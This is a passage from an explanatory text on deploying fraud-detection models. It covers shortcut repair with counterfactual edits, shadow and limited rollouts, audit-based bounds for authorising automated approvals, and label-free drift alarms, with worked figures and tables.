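The validator's mistakes matter more when the edits cover only some of the shortcuts. Suppose the core signal is right 95% of the time and one uncovered shortcut is right 90% of the time. The model then stays correct on every group only while fewer than 5.6% of the accepted edits have changed the true label. With full coverage, the limit is 50%. Both limits assume equally common classes. When the classes are unequal, coverage is full and the core signal is nearly perfect, the limit falls to the rarer class's share of the data. If 1% of cases are fraud, it would be too many for about 1% of accepted edits to have changed the true label.

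Alavi tested the theory on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut.

| Shortcuts covered | Only watermark misleads | Only background misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | not given | 93.4% |
| Watermark | not given | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | not given | not given | 98.2% |

Covering either shortcut lowered accuracy in the group where the other shortcut was misleading, as the theory predicts. With only the background covered and 5% of the edits bad, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The limits Alavi had calculated beforehand were too generous because they ignored the unequal class sizes. The correction for class size came after this failure, so the experiment is weaker evidence for the correction. In another test, on cats and dogs with four shortcuts, accuracy declined gradually as bad edits increased,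 whereas the theory predicts a sharp limit.

Alavi's repair, PEEL, tries candidate edits, measures how much each one changes the model's output, has a person or program audit a sample, and retrains on the edits that pass. With exact edits, it reached a worst-group accuracy of about 94% on both Waterbirds and UrbanCars, better than DFR. With edits made by an image generator, it reached 80% and 72%, and on CelebA it did no better than ordinary training. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted background edits had changed the background.

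Fraud data may suit the method better, since replacing a merchant category in a table is easier than repainting a lake in an image, but the previous section's precautions for edits still apply.

### Running the model in shadow

The repaired model should first run in shadow mode, like the silent trials in hospitals described earlier, while the old system still makes the decisions. This reveals practical faults, such as a feature that arrives too late to be used, without putting customers at risk.

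Shadow running also lets the team compare two candidates with few labels, because it needs labels only where they disagree. Among the 100,000 production payments, A flags 2,512 that B doesn't, and B flags 4,832 that A doesn't. In random samples of 100 from each group, about 25 of A's extra alarms would be fraud and probably no more than one or two of B's. Those 200 labels would be enough to show that A is the better choice, even though validation on 10,000 payments favored B.

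The trial can't show how customers and thieves will react to the new decisions. It also produces no outcomes for payments the old system blocks, unless the firm lets some of them through.

### Giving it a small share of the decisions

In a limited rollout, the new model makes real decisions for a small random share of customers. The firm should assign each card to one model for all its payments. Otherwise, a thief whose payment the new model declines could try again and get the old model.

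A rollout of 5,000 payments would quickly expose rule B, which would refuse about 245 genuine gift card purchases and miss 45 of the 50 frauds. Complaints about the refusals would arrive within days, long before most of the fraud reports. The firm should decide in advance how many refusals or complaints will make it switch back.

Small improvements take much longer to confirm. Suppose the new model misses 20% of fraud and the old one 30%, which reduces undetected fraud from 3 to 2 payments in every 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the firm would need two groups of about 39,000 payments each. It would then have to wait for the disputes to come in.

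### Using fresh audits to decide what to automate

After release, the firm needs to know whether the model's automatic decisions are still safe. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, from August 2026, proves that past labels and current scores can't guarantee this by themselves. Two scenarios can have identical records up to today, even if every payment the model is about to approve is genuine in one and fraudulent in the other. The firm can't tell from the records which scenario it is in, so any guarantee has to assume a limit on how fast the risk can change.

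The paper's framework makes that assumption explicit. The model may approve low-scoring payments and block high-scoring ones, and staff review the rest. To decide whether automatic approval is allowed, the firm follows these steps:

1. Select payments for audit at random, with a fixed probability, and find out whether each was fraudulent.
2. Choose which period's audits to use before looking at the results.
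3. From k frauds in n audited approvals, calculate an upper limit U on the fraud rate.
4. Add an allowance for change, L × the average age of the audits, where L is the fastest rise in risk the firm considers plausible.
5. Approve automatically only if the total is within the firm's risk limit. Otherwise, send the payments to staff.

U is the largest rate p for which n × kl(k/n, p) = ln(1/δ), where kl(a, p) = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − p)] and δ is the accepted probability of error. The framework uses a very small δ because it checks many thresholds and dates.

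In one example from online payments, 6,643 audits had found 85 frauds, a rate of 1.28%. U was 1.906%, below the 2% limit, so the framework allowed approval on the assumption that the risk wasn't changing. The audits were 15 days old on average, so this threshold would have failed if the firm had allowed for a rise of even 0.007 percentage points a day. The fraud rate among the payments approved that day turned out to be 1.48%.

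The next table shows the share of decisions automated in three datasets. The allowance is the assumed rise in risk per period, as a share of the risk limit.

| Allowance per period | Online payments (days) | European cards (hours) | Bitcoin, Elliptic++ (time steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

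Automation therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how much the risk rises, which nobody can determine from the data. In simulations where the risk was rising, assuming no change led to unsafe authorisation in up to 99.96% of cases. Assuming half the true rise led to it in up to 61% of cases, and assuming the correct rise in up to 4%.

Auditing more cases can reduce automation, because audits use the same staff as ordinary reviews. For the online payments, staff had to check 27.0% of cases when the firm audited 5%, 23.2% when it audited 10% and 37.6% when it audited 30%.

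The study simulated the audits and the label delays, so it doesn't show what a real fraud department would save. The guarantee also covers the number of frauds, not their value. In the European card data, the share of approved money lost to fraud was about three times the share of approved payments that were fraudulent.

### Drift alarms and what they miss

Random audits are slow and expensive, so firms also watch for changes in the inputs, which they can do without labels. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) describe a detector developed at American Express for very large datasets. It uses the training data, a reference set from the same period, and the new data.

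1. Divide each set into n batches of equal size.
2. Measure the distance between each training batch and a reference batch, and between the same training batch and a new batch.
3. Subtract one distance from the other, which gives n differences.
4. Raise an alarm if a paired t-test shows that their average is unlikely to be zero.

Comparing small batches is much faster than comparing whole datasets. The team can use any measure of distance, but the choice determines which changes the team will notice. The table shows how often four versions of the test missed a change in simulated data with 100 features. The last version tests each feature separately and doesn't use batches.

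| Distance measure | Averages up by 0.04 | Variances up by 1% | Correlations up from 0 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 1% | 96% | 63% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 91% | 16% | 5% |
| Earth mover's distance | 89% | 16% | 93% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, by feature | 0% | 95% | 91% |

All four methods raised false alarms in 3% to 6% of the runs where nothing had changed. None was good at finding all three kinds of change, so a firm should run more than one. Testing features separately is common and simple, but it can't detect a change in how features combine, which was the most revealing change in the gift card example.

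The batched versions mostly did better than the standard method, which compares whole sets and repeats the comparison after shuffling the cases. But the researchers gave every method the same computing budget, so the standard method used only about 100 cases or fewer per set, while the batched versions used 5,000 or 10,000. The advantage would be smaller for a firm that could run the tests for longer. All the data were simulated from normal distributions, so the error rates may be quite different for real payments.

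Alarms that monitor only inputs can't detect pure concept shift. Suppose thieves discover a new gift card scam and imitate ordinary customers well enough that the mix of payments doesn't change. The fraud rate among gift cards could rise from 2% to 20% without changing any distance in the table. These alarms also go off for harmless changes in the inputs. When one goes off, it is therefore better to label more cases before deciding whether to retrain the model.

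The firm should keep auditing random payments even when there are no alarms. In a monthly sample of 200 gift card payments, the new scam would raise the number of frauds from about 4 to about 40. But reliably detecting a rise from 2% to 4% would take more than 1,000 audited payments before the change and as many after it.
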